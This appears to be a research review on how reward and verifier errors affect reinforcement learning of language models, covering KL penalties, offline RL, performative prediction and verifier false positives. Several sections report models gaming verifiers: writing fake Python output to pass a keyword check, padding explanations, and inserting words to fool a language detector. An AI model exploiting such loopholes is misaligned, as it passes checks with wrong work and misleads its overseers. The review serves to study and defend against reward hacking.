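The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of μ(x)/ρ(x), so it can stay small while a policy makes very rare events much more common. This matters when errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach any average observed reward, however high, while its KL divergence from the starting policy is as close to zero as desired.

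Suppose the observed reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy could make rewards above 1,000 happen 1% of the time instead of once in a billion attempts. This would raise the average reward by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. It could instead make rewards above a million happen once in 100,000 attempts, which would raise the average by the same amount at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. A policy can therefore get the same gain with less KL divergence by exploiting more extreme errors.

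If rewards above t had probability e^(−t), the same two changes would each raise the average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence of about 10. With the heavy tail, the chi-squared divergence would be about 100,000 for the first change and 100 million for the second, so a chi-squared penalty would block both.

If the true reward has a light tail, a policy with a KL divergence near zero from the starting policy must have nearly the same average true reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true reward are independent and both have light tails, and true reward has no upper limit, then gradually relaxing the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

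Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for extreme inputs, but a policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of over 13. Rewards that are always 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail, so this failure doesn't arise in RLVR. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more often produce other policies.

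Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model errs only on responses within one standard deviation of average. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as selection becomes stricter, the chosen responses approach average quality, because only mediocre responses can have very high scores. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence of this kind explains the falling scores Gao and colleagues found.

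Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early in their reinforcement learning runs. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

### Reinforcement learning on data that others collected

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, and can't try new actions during training. If the choice of data is what matters, such an agent should tolerate wrong rewards better than one that explores.

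Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents tolerate wrong rewards better than one might expect. They replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. In a task where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, agents trained on the wrong rewards often hopped better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true rewards.

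These errors can't have averaged out, since the altered rewards are either uninformative or misleading. Li and colleagues attribute the result to both the algorithms and the data. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences the data don't show, which keeps the agent in familiar situations. The data are also often favourable, because recording stops when the robot falls, so long records mostly show good hopping. An agent that tries to stay within the data for as long as possible will then hop well, whatever its reward.

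They illustrate this with a small grid with a key and some lava. Every recorded attempt that touched the lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards, but an agent that copied the recorded actions did not.

The tolerance disappeared when the data were less favourable. Some datasets mixed the behaviour of many different policies, so an agent could behave well or badly while staying within the data. On these datasets, agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with true rewards. In another task, which involved a running robot that can't fall, every record had the same length. Agents trained with wrong rewards on that task mostly did no better than copying the data.

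Fixed data therefore aren't enough to protect an agent. An offline learner might be trained on a record of a random walk over all 25 tiles of the corrupt grid. The record has plenty of data about the corrupt tile, always with the wrong reward, so pessimism gives the learner no reason to avoid that tile. After training, the learner could walk there and stay, and B would be 25, even though it chose none of its training data. The formula concerns the situations that the finished policy visits, so the view needs to cover the situations a learner chooses after training as well as the data it chooses during training.

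### Supervised learners that affect their data

Active learning, in which a supervised learner picks the examples to label, is nearly the reverse of this case. Suppose 5% of the digits in the post are smudged, and the clerk mislabels 30% of those but no others. In a random sample, 1.5% of the labels are wrong. If the learner mostly picks digits that are hard for it to classify, and half of its picks are smudged, 15% are wrong. But the learner can't choose which digits arrive in the post, so even if it got every smudged digit wrong, it would lose at most 5 percentage points of accuracy.

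Other supervised models do influence the data they are used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts whether borrowers will default. The bank charges higher interest to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. The paper uses D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. In ordinary supervised learning, D doesn't depend on θ.

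In a simple case, each person has a feature X that is +1 or −1, and the model predicts a probability of ½ + θX for some outcome. The actual probability is ½ + μX + aθX, where a measures how much the prediction influences the outcome. With μ = 0.2 and a = 0.2, a model trained on data from before anyone used predictions learns θ = 0.2. Once the bank uses that model, the actual probabilities correspond to θ = 0.24, so the bank retrains. Further rounds of retraining give 0.248 and then 0.2496, and θ converges to μ/(1 − a) = 0.25, where the predictions are accurate.

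But the value with the lowest squared error is μ/(1 − 2a), or about 0.33. A model with that value gives people with X = +1 a probability of 83%, when the actual figure is 77%. Its error is lower than the accurate model's because its exaggerated predictions make the outcomes themselves more certain. A supervised learner that took account of its own influence could therefore lower its error by distorting its predictions, even if every label were correct.

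Ordinary retraining ignores that influence because it treats each new batch of data as given. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to any algorithm that updates as data arrive and whose average regret shrinks to zero. Perdomo and colleagues also note that any problem of this type can be restated as a reinforcement learning problem. When predictions affect which inputs arrive, B is no longer fixed at 1, and a model could increase the share of inputs on which its labels are wrong without anyone intending it.

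### The same weak supervisor for two methods

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They used a small language model to supervise a larger one. The small model first wrote example answers, often wrong, and the larger model learned to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. A second version of the small model then judged pairs of the larger model's answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

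Ye and colleagues tested four combinations of models and tasks in mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. The fine-tuned model outperformed its supervisor in all four, though it did worse than one trained on correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes lowered performance. The model overoptimised the unreliable judgements when the penalty was weak, and a strong penalty kept it from changing enough to correct the mistakes it had learned from the examples. DPO did improve the model when a perfect judge compared the answers.

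This supports the third view less than it first appears to, because DPO's data were partly fixed too. People or a small model supplied the examples for fine-tuning, whereas DPO used answers from the model being trained. But in each round, the current model wrote pairs of answers, the supervisor judged them, and training used those judgements without collecting more until the next round. Within a round, DPO learns from a fixed dataset much as a classifier does, yet a weak penalty led to overoptimisation after just one round.

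In a further experiment, people under time pressure wrote the examples and judged the pairs. Ye and colleagues collected comparisons for one penalty strength and reused them for the others, so most of the models learned from answers that a different model had written. The models with weak penalties improved quickly and then plateaued. This is weak evidence of overoptimisation, since a plateau can have other causes.

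The formula for B can explain these results, but only because it refers to what the trained model writes. Fine-tuning pulls the model towards the example answers. DPO rewards a difference between two answers, and the model can increase that difference by moving to answers that are rare or absent in the comparisons. The origin of the training data doesn't limit how far the model moves.

Distance from the original model doesn't explain everything, however. Ye and colleagues also used the comparisons to repair the examples. In each round, models trained on one half of the examples proposed new answers for the other half, and the supervisor chose between the old answer and the new one. At most 15% of the examples changed per round, and the researchers then trained a fresh model on the result. This worked better than DPO with the same unreliable supervisor, even though the new models ended up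 with a larger KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model than the DPO models did.

A likely reason is that the judge could do less harm. It chose between two answers, which is best-of-n selection with n = 2, so a single choice could at most double any answer's frequency relative to an even mix of old and proposed answers. The rest of the change came from supervised training on the repaired examples. The judgements still mattered, because performance fell when Ye and colleagues accepted new answers without them.

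The comparison between fine-tuning and DPO is imperfect because writing an answer and judging a pair are different tasks, and the small model may make more mistakes, or more systematic ones, in one than in the other. DPO also differs from RLVR, which scores new responses throughout training, and Ye and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to methods like RLVR.

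## Does the error depend on what the agent does?

Two verifiers that accept every right response and a fifth of the wrong ones both have a false positive rate of 20% and a J of 0.8, but they can differ in which wrong responses they accept. If a verifier accepts them at random, the policy can't learn to cause the errors. If it instead accepts those that contain the word "therefore", which happens to appear in a fifth of them, a wrong response gets a reward of 1 with the word and 0 without it. The policy then gets the same reward for writing the word as for solving the problem.

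The evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong rewards comes mostly from random flips, whereas the agents in the lagoon and on the corrupt tile had found a reward error they could exploit repeatedly. Reinforcement learning may therefore tolerate random errors but not repeatable ones. Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding both random and systematic errors to the same task.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

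The researchers trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so they could add any error to the reward and still measure the true reward throughout training. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, for 500 steps with four responses per query. With a perfect verifier, the share of correct answers rose from about 0.2 to 0.9.

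With random errors, the verifier accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers, or rejected 20% or 50% of right ones. For systematic false negatives, it rejected right answers in responses that used a common marker for displayed equations, or in responses that lacked it. For systematic false positives, it accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, or any response containing a keyword, either "Certainly" or "python". The table gives the percentage of right answers on 500 new sums after training.

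| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the equation marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
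| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected half of OLMo's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points short after 500 steps, and it isn't clear whether longer training would have closed that gap. But in both models, every systematic false positive did more damage than any of the other errors. Accuracy rose and then plateaued with near misses and "Certainly", but fell far below where it had started with "python". Three repeats with different random seeds gave the same pattern, as did shorter runs on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

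The plateau follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. When the verifier accepted near misses, the false positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, all four responses to a query usually passed, so their advantages were zero and the model had almost nothing left to learn from.

False negatives do less lasting harm because a policy can often learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic. A policy can't avoid the error if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, because no correct response would earn a reward.

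### Why one keyword did so much more harm

When the keyword was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly reasoned correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as its output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues capture this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

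C(t) = the average of A* over all responses that contain t,

where A* is the advantage a response would get from a perfect verifier. It is positive if responses with the trigger are right more often than average, and negative if they are right less often.

Suppose a model writes 100 responses to a query and 20 are correct. With a perfect verifier, the average reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so correct responses have an advantage of +2 and wrong ones −0.5. Twelve responses contain the phrase "in total", and six of those are correct, so the phrase's conditional advantage (the average advantage of the responses containing it) is (6 × 2 − 6 × 0.5)/12 = 0.75. Another twelve responses contain the word "print" and are all wrong, so the word's conditional advantage is −0.5.

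Now suppose the verifier accepts every response that contains "in total". Training makes the phrase more common until nearly every response contains it and passes. If half of these responses are right, accuracy stalls at about 50%, which is better than 20% but may be well below what training with a perfect verifier would have achieved. If the verifier accepts "print" instead, training can end with only wrong responses, all of which pass.

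Whether this happens also depends on how common the trigger is at the start. In groups of four, a word that appears in 12% of responses turns up in about 40% of groups, while one that appears in 1% turns up in about 4%. If "print" is as rare as 1%, nearly all the rewarded responses are correct, and the model may stop writing "print" as it learns to produce more correct responses. A rare phrase with a positive conditional advantage can still spread, because it becomes more common as the model improves at the task.

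To test this, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

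The last phrase comes from the prompt, which the model ended up repeating instead of answering. Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency, but this product doesn't rank the four runs correctly. It is highest for "to the result", yet "let me verify" did much better with a negative product. The two numbers have to be read separately, and the evidence covers only phrases with an initial frequency between 5% and 15%.

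Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain why frequency matters. They show that a trait's change in frequency during an update equals its covariance with the factor by which the update multiplies each response's probability. Biologists know this as the Price equation. For a trait that a response either has or lacks, it reduces to

change in frequency = f(w − 1),

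where f is the share of responses with the trait and w is the average factor for those responses. If an update makes them 10% more likely, a trait at 12% gains 1.2 percentage points and a trait at 1% gains 0.1. A trait that never appears gains nothing. This fits what happened when Egashira and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python". The planted error had no false positives to reward, and the model learned about as well as with a perfect verifier.

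Soubki and colleagues also found that a trait can spread when the reward contains no errors. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which the user suggested an answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. Following suggestions had a positive conditional advantage, as "add the first" did.

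A trigger must also work reliably for models to exploit it. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models no longer exploited it. Right answers always passed, so an unreliable trigger earned less reward on average than solving the sum.

### A smaller error that did more harm

If the correct answer is 100, a verifier with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues kept only one side of this range, for example from 100 to 110. The new verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it did worse, especially OLMo.

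Suppose a model's answers fall within 5 of the value it aims for. With the symmetric range, a model that aims at 100 always passes, so aiming elsewhere can't earn it more reward. With the one-sided range, a model that aims at 100 fails about half the time, while one that aims at 105 always passes. Training with the one-sided range therefore pushes the model towards answers that are too high. The symmetric range stops rewarding further improvement, but it doesn't favour errors in one direction.

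### The error rate changes during training

The one-sided range started with a lower false positive rate than the symmetric one, but both rates ended up close to 1, so the verifiers' rates measured before training did not hold for the trained models.

The false positive rate before training can be misleading, as the phrase "reason step by" shows. Before training, OLMo answered about 16% of sums correctly, and 12.8% of its responses contained the phrase. Even if all of those responses were wrong, the initial false positive rate was at most about 15%, so J was at least 0.85. Accuracy still fell to 2% after training. With the verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, J was only 0.5, but OLMo reached 87.4%.

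Measuring J later in training would not have revealed the danger either. A verifier without false negatives has a J of 1 minus its false positive rate, so its J can't be negative. The equation in *Rate or Fate?* therefore predicts that accuracy will never fall, but it assumes that every wrong response has the same chance of passing.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition under which reward rises while accuracy falls. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right response, accuracy is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

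p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted responses shift towards errors, and the right side is the accuracy gained as more responses are accepted. If the share of responses accepted, p, rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while the share of those that are wrong, q, rises from 0.25 to 0.6, the reward goes up by half but accuracy drops from 30% to 24%. The shift towards errors can reinforce itself, because wrong responses influence the update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones.

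Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect the problem from the training record without some outside information about correctness. The verifier would give the same verdicts whether the responses it accepts are right or wrong, so the record would look the same. This resembles Everitt and colleagues' argument from pairs of environments.

Some systematic false positives don't become more common during training. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier accept responses within a certain range of lengths, the false positive rate usually stayed below 0.3 and the errors only delayed training. Ranges near 300 were easier to exploit, probably because responses settled at about that length even with a perfect verifier.

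There is less evidence about how error rates change with real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that accepted 32% of wrong answers from weaker models and 83% from stronger ones. But these figures compare different models, not one model during training. For verifiers with answer keys, they consider it largely a hypothesis that error rates change as a model trains.

### Whether many queries share the error

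The invented example doesn't explain why the models trained with "python" were hardly ever right. In the example, 20 responses were right and 12 contained "print", and a verifier that accepts both gives all 32 the same advantage. If training multiplied the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, the model would end up right 62.5% of the time (20 out of 32).

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers an explanation based on the parameters that a language model shares across queries. An update on one query also affects the model's responses to others. If the verifier accepts a particular wrong response to most queries, updates on all of those queries make that response more likely. If the verifier accepts it for only one query, the response scores below average on the rest, and those updates make it less likely. Writing Python was rewarded on every sum, whereas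 each sum had a different right answer.

One experiment tested this with a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem, so the number of errors stayed fixed and only the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied. Before training, about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers was on wrong ones. This fell to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and rose to 16% when they all shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% in the first case and 84.0% in the second.

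The shared error varied widely between runs, which the average does not show. It ended below its starting level in five of the ten runs, and one run collapsed. At three times the learning rate, the shared error grew in all ten runs, while errors specific to one problem still shrank. When each problem had its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer no longer made a clear difference, which supports the proposed mechanism.

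Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer gave accuracy 8 points higher than removing the problem-specific ones at the lower learning rate, and 38 points higher at the higher rate. However, the model had only about 100,000 parameters, and the researchers had planted the errors in its earlier training. They regard the extension to language models as a hypothesis. That hypothesis would fit Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, where weak programming tests kept accepting certain wrong programs for certain tasks, but the rewarded share of such programs did not grow.

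### How far the distinction settles the dispute

Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies and conclude that distinguishing random from systematic errors resolves most of the apparent contradictions. For example, Plesner and colleagues mainly studied random flips, whereas Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys matched the model's own mistakes. According to the review, random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit either lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

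Some failures with real verifiers resemble those with planted keywords. One language-model judge tended to approve responses that opened with words that usually introduce reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

The error rate still matters. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They also leave several disagreements open, including what caused Qwen's gains from random rewards and whether designers should prioritise avoiding false positives or maximising J.

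The categories are also easier to apply after training than before, because often the only way to find out whether a policy can exploit an error is to train the policy. This makes it harder for a result to contradict the review's main conclusion.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several important results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. The studies differ so much in models and training budgets that Gupta and Joshi compare the direction of effects but not their size.

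### A test with an exact verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of error outside mathematics. In its task, software rules allow or block an AI agent's actions based on ten features, such as the user's role and where data would go. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to explain the decisions, and its true reward depended on citing those features and no irrelevant ones.

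Before training, the researchers measured each faulty verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also checked whether the verifier scored explanations too high or too low on average. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table shows two final values, they come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average bias | Final true reward |
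|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.209 | Too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only that no deciding feature is missing | 0.193 | Too high | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision itself | 0.453 | Too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | Too low | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | Too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
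| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.351 | Too low | 0.641 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.066 | Too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses related features | 0.036 | Too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.090 | Too low | 0.865 |

When the verifier checked only that the cited features were enough, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The average number cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The verifier's average score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true reward fell. The verifier that checked only the decision gave every response in a group the same reward on 137 of 150 steps, so training almost stopped. Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but mostly ranked explanations correctly did little or no harm, which makes sense because GRPO compares responses with one another.

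Misreading features at rates of 15% and 30% left the true reward below its starting level and did about as much damage as padding. This doesn't fit a simple contrast between harmless noise and harmful exploitation. The errors aren't entirely random in Egashira and colleagues' sense, because their effect on the reward depends on which features an explanation cites. A rate of 15% per feature also affects about 80% of explanations.

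In these runs, the damage rose with selection error. For a given selection error and share of training steps that gave any learning signal, it was about 2.3 times as large when the verifier scored explanations too high. The researchers had fitted this pattern after training, so they repeated the work with new software and a second model. Padding lowered the true reward in all ten new comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven. But the loss was only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the possible causes they tested explained the difference.

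Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that an audit before training can predict the type of failure, although Egashira and colleagues had found initial error rates a poor guide. One likely reason is that Arunkumar and colleagues wrote the test explanations themselves instead of relying on the starting model's output. They included some explanations that cited every feature, so the audit covered padding before the model had learned to do it. This kind of audit can't detect loopholes that its designers didn't think to include.

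## Does training find new errors or amplify ones the model already makes?

If training only made existing errors more common, an audit of the starting model could find most of the loopholes that matter, but it would miss errors that first appear during training. Updates reinforce only responses the policy has already produced, so an error that seems new was usually just rare before. Researchers disagree about what happens to these rare errors. Some hold that training keeps the ratio of errors the grader accepts to correct responses the same as in the starting model, while others hold that it raises the share of these errors, sometimes until almost nothing else is left.

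### Training as a filter

The first account rests on a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of response y to some query, r(y) its reward and β the weight of the penalty. The policy with the highest expected reward after the penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. Li and colleagues call this a filter, and use it as the baseline for measuring what real training does.

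Suppose a model gives three responses to a query, and the verifier accepts the right one and one of the wrong ones.

| Response | Reward | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 30% | 62.3% | 73.0% | 75% |
| Wrong but accepted | 1 | 10% | 20.8% | 24.3% | 25% |
| Wrong and rejected | 0 | 60% | 16.9% | 2.7% | 0% |

Each column has three right responses for every accepted error. A developer would get the same result as the last column by drawing responses from the starting model until one passed. Filtering this way makes the error two and a half times as common, but it also raises accuracy. If the verifier accepts every right response, filtering can never lower accuracy on a query, so it can't explain why Qwen's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 0.6% when the verifier accepted anything containing "python".

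However, a rise in the overall share of errors among accepted responses doesn't refute the filter. Suppose 80% of responses to an easy query pass and 5% of those are wrong, while 10% of responses to a hard query pass and half of those are wrong. With equal numbers of responses to each query, errors make up 10% of all accepted responses. A strong filter makes every response pass on both queries, which raises that figure to 27.5%, even though the share of errors among accepted responses to each query hasn't changed. The overall figure rises because the hard query now contributes a larger fraction of the accepted responses. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the share for each query and then averaging.

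Real training also takes many small steps, often with no penalty, and may not end up at this optimum. Li and colleagues give the rate of change for a model that can adjust each response to a query independently. If two accepted responses have probabilities π₁ and π₂, and a share V of all responses passes, then

d/dt log(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − V).

Training widens the lead of whichever response is more common at the start. In the table's example, this favours the right response, which starts at 30% against the error's 10%. If those probabilities were swapped, it would favour the error. The effect fades as V approaches 1, because little is left to learn.

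### Reinforcement without a goal

Turner (2022) makes the related argument, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that an agent can earn a lot of reward without having reward as its goal. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so no update has strengthened button-pressing, even if the robot could work out what the button does. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for agents that would reliably choose getting the reward over finishing the task if they could have only one.

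The theorems about agents that settle on wrong rewards assume thorough exploration. Turner points out that people don't inevitably become addicted to a drug just because it would be very rewarding, since most never try it. Real agents won't try everything either, so a guarantee that they find the highest reward doesn't apply to them.

But the argument still allows errors to spread. If the robot hit the button by accident while exploring, the update would make it more likely to do so again, and Turner advises keeping the button out of its reach. The essay covers methods that adjust the policy directly, such as PPO, and leaves open how starting from a pretrained language model would affect the argument. Whether capable models knowingly pursue a grader's approval is a separate question.

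### Weak tests and strengthened ones

Zhang tested the selection account on naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a standard set of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 of the problems, rewarding it either for passing the original tests or for passing the extra ones. The two training setups used the same problems, random seeds and amount of computing, with five runs of 400 steps each. Zhang registered the main comparisons before collecting the data.

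The models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training. On 292 new problems, which Zhang scored with the extra tests, they were only 0.20 points behind the other models. The 90% interval runs from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind, well inside the limit of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. But training with either set of tests raised scores on new problems by only about 2 to 3 points, so there was little improvement for the weak tests to reduce.

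Failing the extra tests doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because some of those tests reject correct code or use invalid inputs. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs in the main experiment that had earned a reward and then failed the extra tests. About 48% contained real mistakes, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The figure was 69% in an earlier version of the audit, and it fell as Zhang identified more faults in the tests. For a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size, the figures were 45% and 63%.

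The share of these false positives among rewarded programs hardly changed during training, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last. They also tended to occur on the same problems where the starting model had already produced them. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the starting model and measured how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the extra ones. This figure had a correlation of 0.80 with the later share of false positives on the same problem. Zhang also checked the untrained models' false positives for 11 recurring errors, and nine were at least as common there as they were after training.

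These results are consistent with training acting as a filter on errors the model already makes, even though there was no KL penalty. The training did reinforce errors. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favoured only incorrect programs.

To check whether 400 steps were too few for growth to appear, Zhang trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, three times with each set of tests, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek runs were precise enough to detect a rise of about 0.4 points per 100 steps, but the Llama runs would have missed a total rise of four points about 63% of the time. All three models had under 2 billion parameters and wrote short programs, so growth in larger models or on longer tasks remains possible.

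### How one query changes the answers to others

Zhang's false positives were mostly wrong programs that differed from problem to problem. Because the model uses the same parameters for all queries, Li and colleagues expect errors that are accepted on most queries to become more common and those accepted on few to become rarer.

Suppose a model answers 64 multiplication problems and writes "47" equally often on each, though it is never correct. Half of all responses pass. Writing "47" then scores 0.5 above the average where the verifier accepts it and 0.5 below where it doesn't. If every update carried over fully to the other problems, the total push on "47" would be as follows:

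- If one problem accepts it, the push is 1 × 0.5 − 63 × 0.5 = −31.
- If 48 problems accept it, the push is 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = +16.
- If 48 accept it but 90% of all responses now pass, the push is 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6.

Training makes an error more common when the share of problems where it is rewarded exceeds the share of responses that pass. Training can therefore amplify an error early on and suppress it later, once the pass rate rises above that share. An error that is rewarded on every problem is never suppressed this way, because the pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

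In a real model, the relevant share depends on how often the model writes the error on each problem and how strongly updates carry over. Li and colleagues compared a version of the rule that accounts for both factors with the exact changes in their small model. It gave the right direction for 93% of the averages they examined but only 70% of individual problems. Other effects of sharing parameters were about as large, so the rule is a rough guide.

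In the experiment with 64 multiplication problems, errors initially made up about 13% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. The table shows the average change in this share over ten runs, in percentage points, when each problem had its own error and when all problems shared one. Adam and plain gradient descent, two ways of turning gradients into updates, both used exact gradients here, while GRPO used samples of eight responses.

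| Method and learning rate | Each problem has its own error | All problems share one error | Runs in which the shared error grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 | 2 of 10 |
| Adam, 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Adam, 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 | 10 of 10 |
| GRPO, 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 | 3 of 10 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 | 10 of 10 |
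| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 | 10 of 10 |

In every row, the shared error grew more or shrank less than the separate ones, depending on the learning rate. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, even the separate errors grew. Sharing doesn't explain that growth, since the errors also grew at this learning rate in a model with separate parameters for each problem.

With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the shared error's final share ranged from 2% to 56% across runs, with a median of 11%. The average was 16%, but without the highest run it would be about 11%, which is below the error's starting share. At this setting, the results show that sharing weakens suppression, but not that it reliably causes growth.

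Li and colleagues also varied the number of wrong answers the verifier accepted for each problem. An eightfold change in this number accounted for 12% of the variation in how the odds of a wrong answer versus a right one changed, while an eightfold change in the number of problems that shared an error accounted for 43%. At least in this small model, the verifier's error rate was therefore a less useful warning sign than the number of problems that shared an error.

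The effect also depended on the starting model. In the main experiment, supervised training had taught the model to make each error mainly on the problems whose rewards would later accept it, so few updates on other problems reduced the error. In a second experiment, the starting model made the shared error about equally often on every problem. Sharing parameters then helped to suppress the error even when the rewards for half of the problems accepted it, and amplification appeared only when the rewards for all of them did.

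Strengthening the KL penalty brought training closer to the filter, as the formula predicts, but it also stopped training from suppressing errors. When each problem had its own error, a penalty weight of 0.3 kept the errors at their starting share, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

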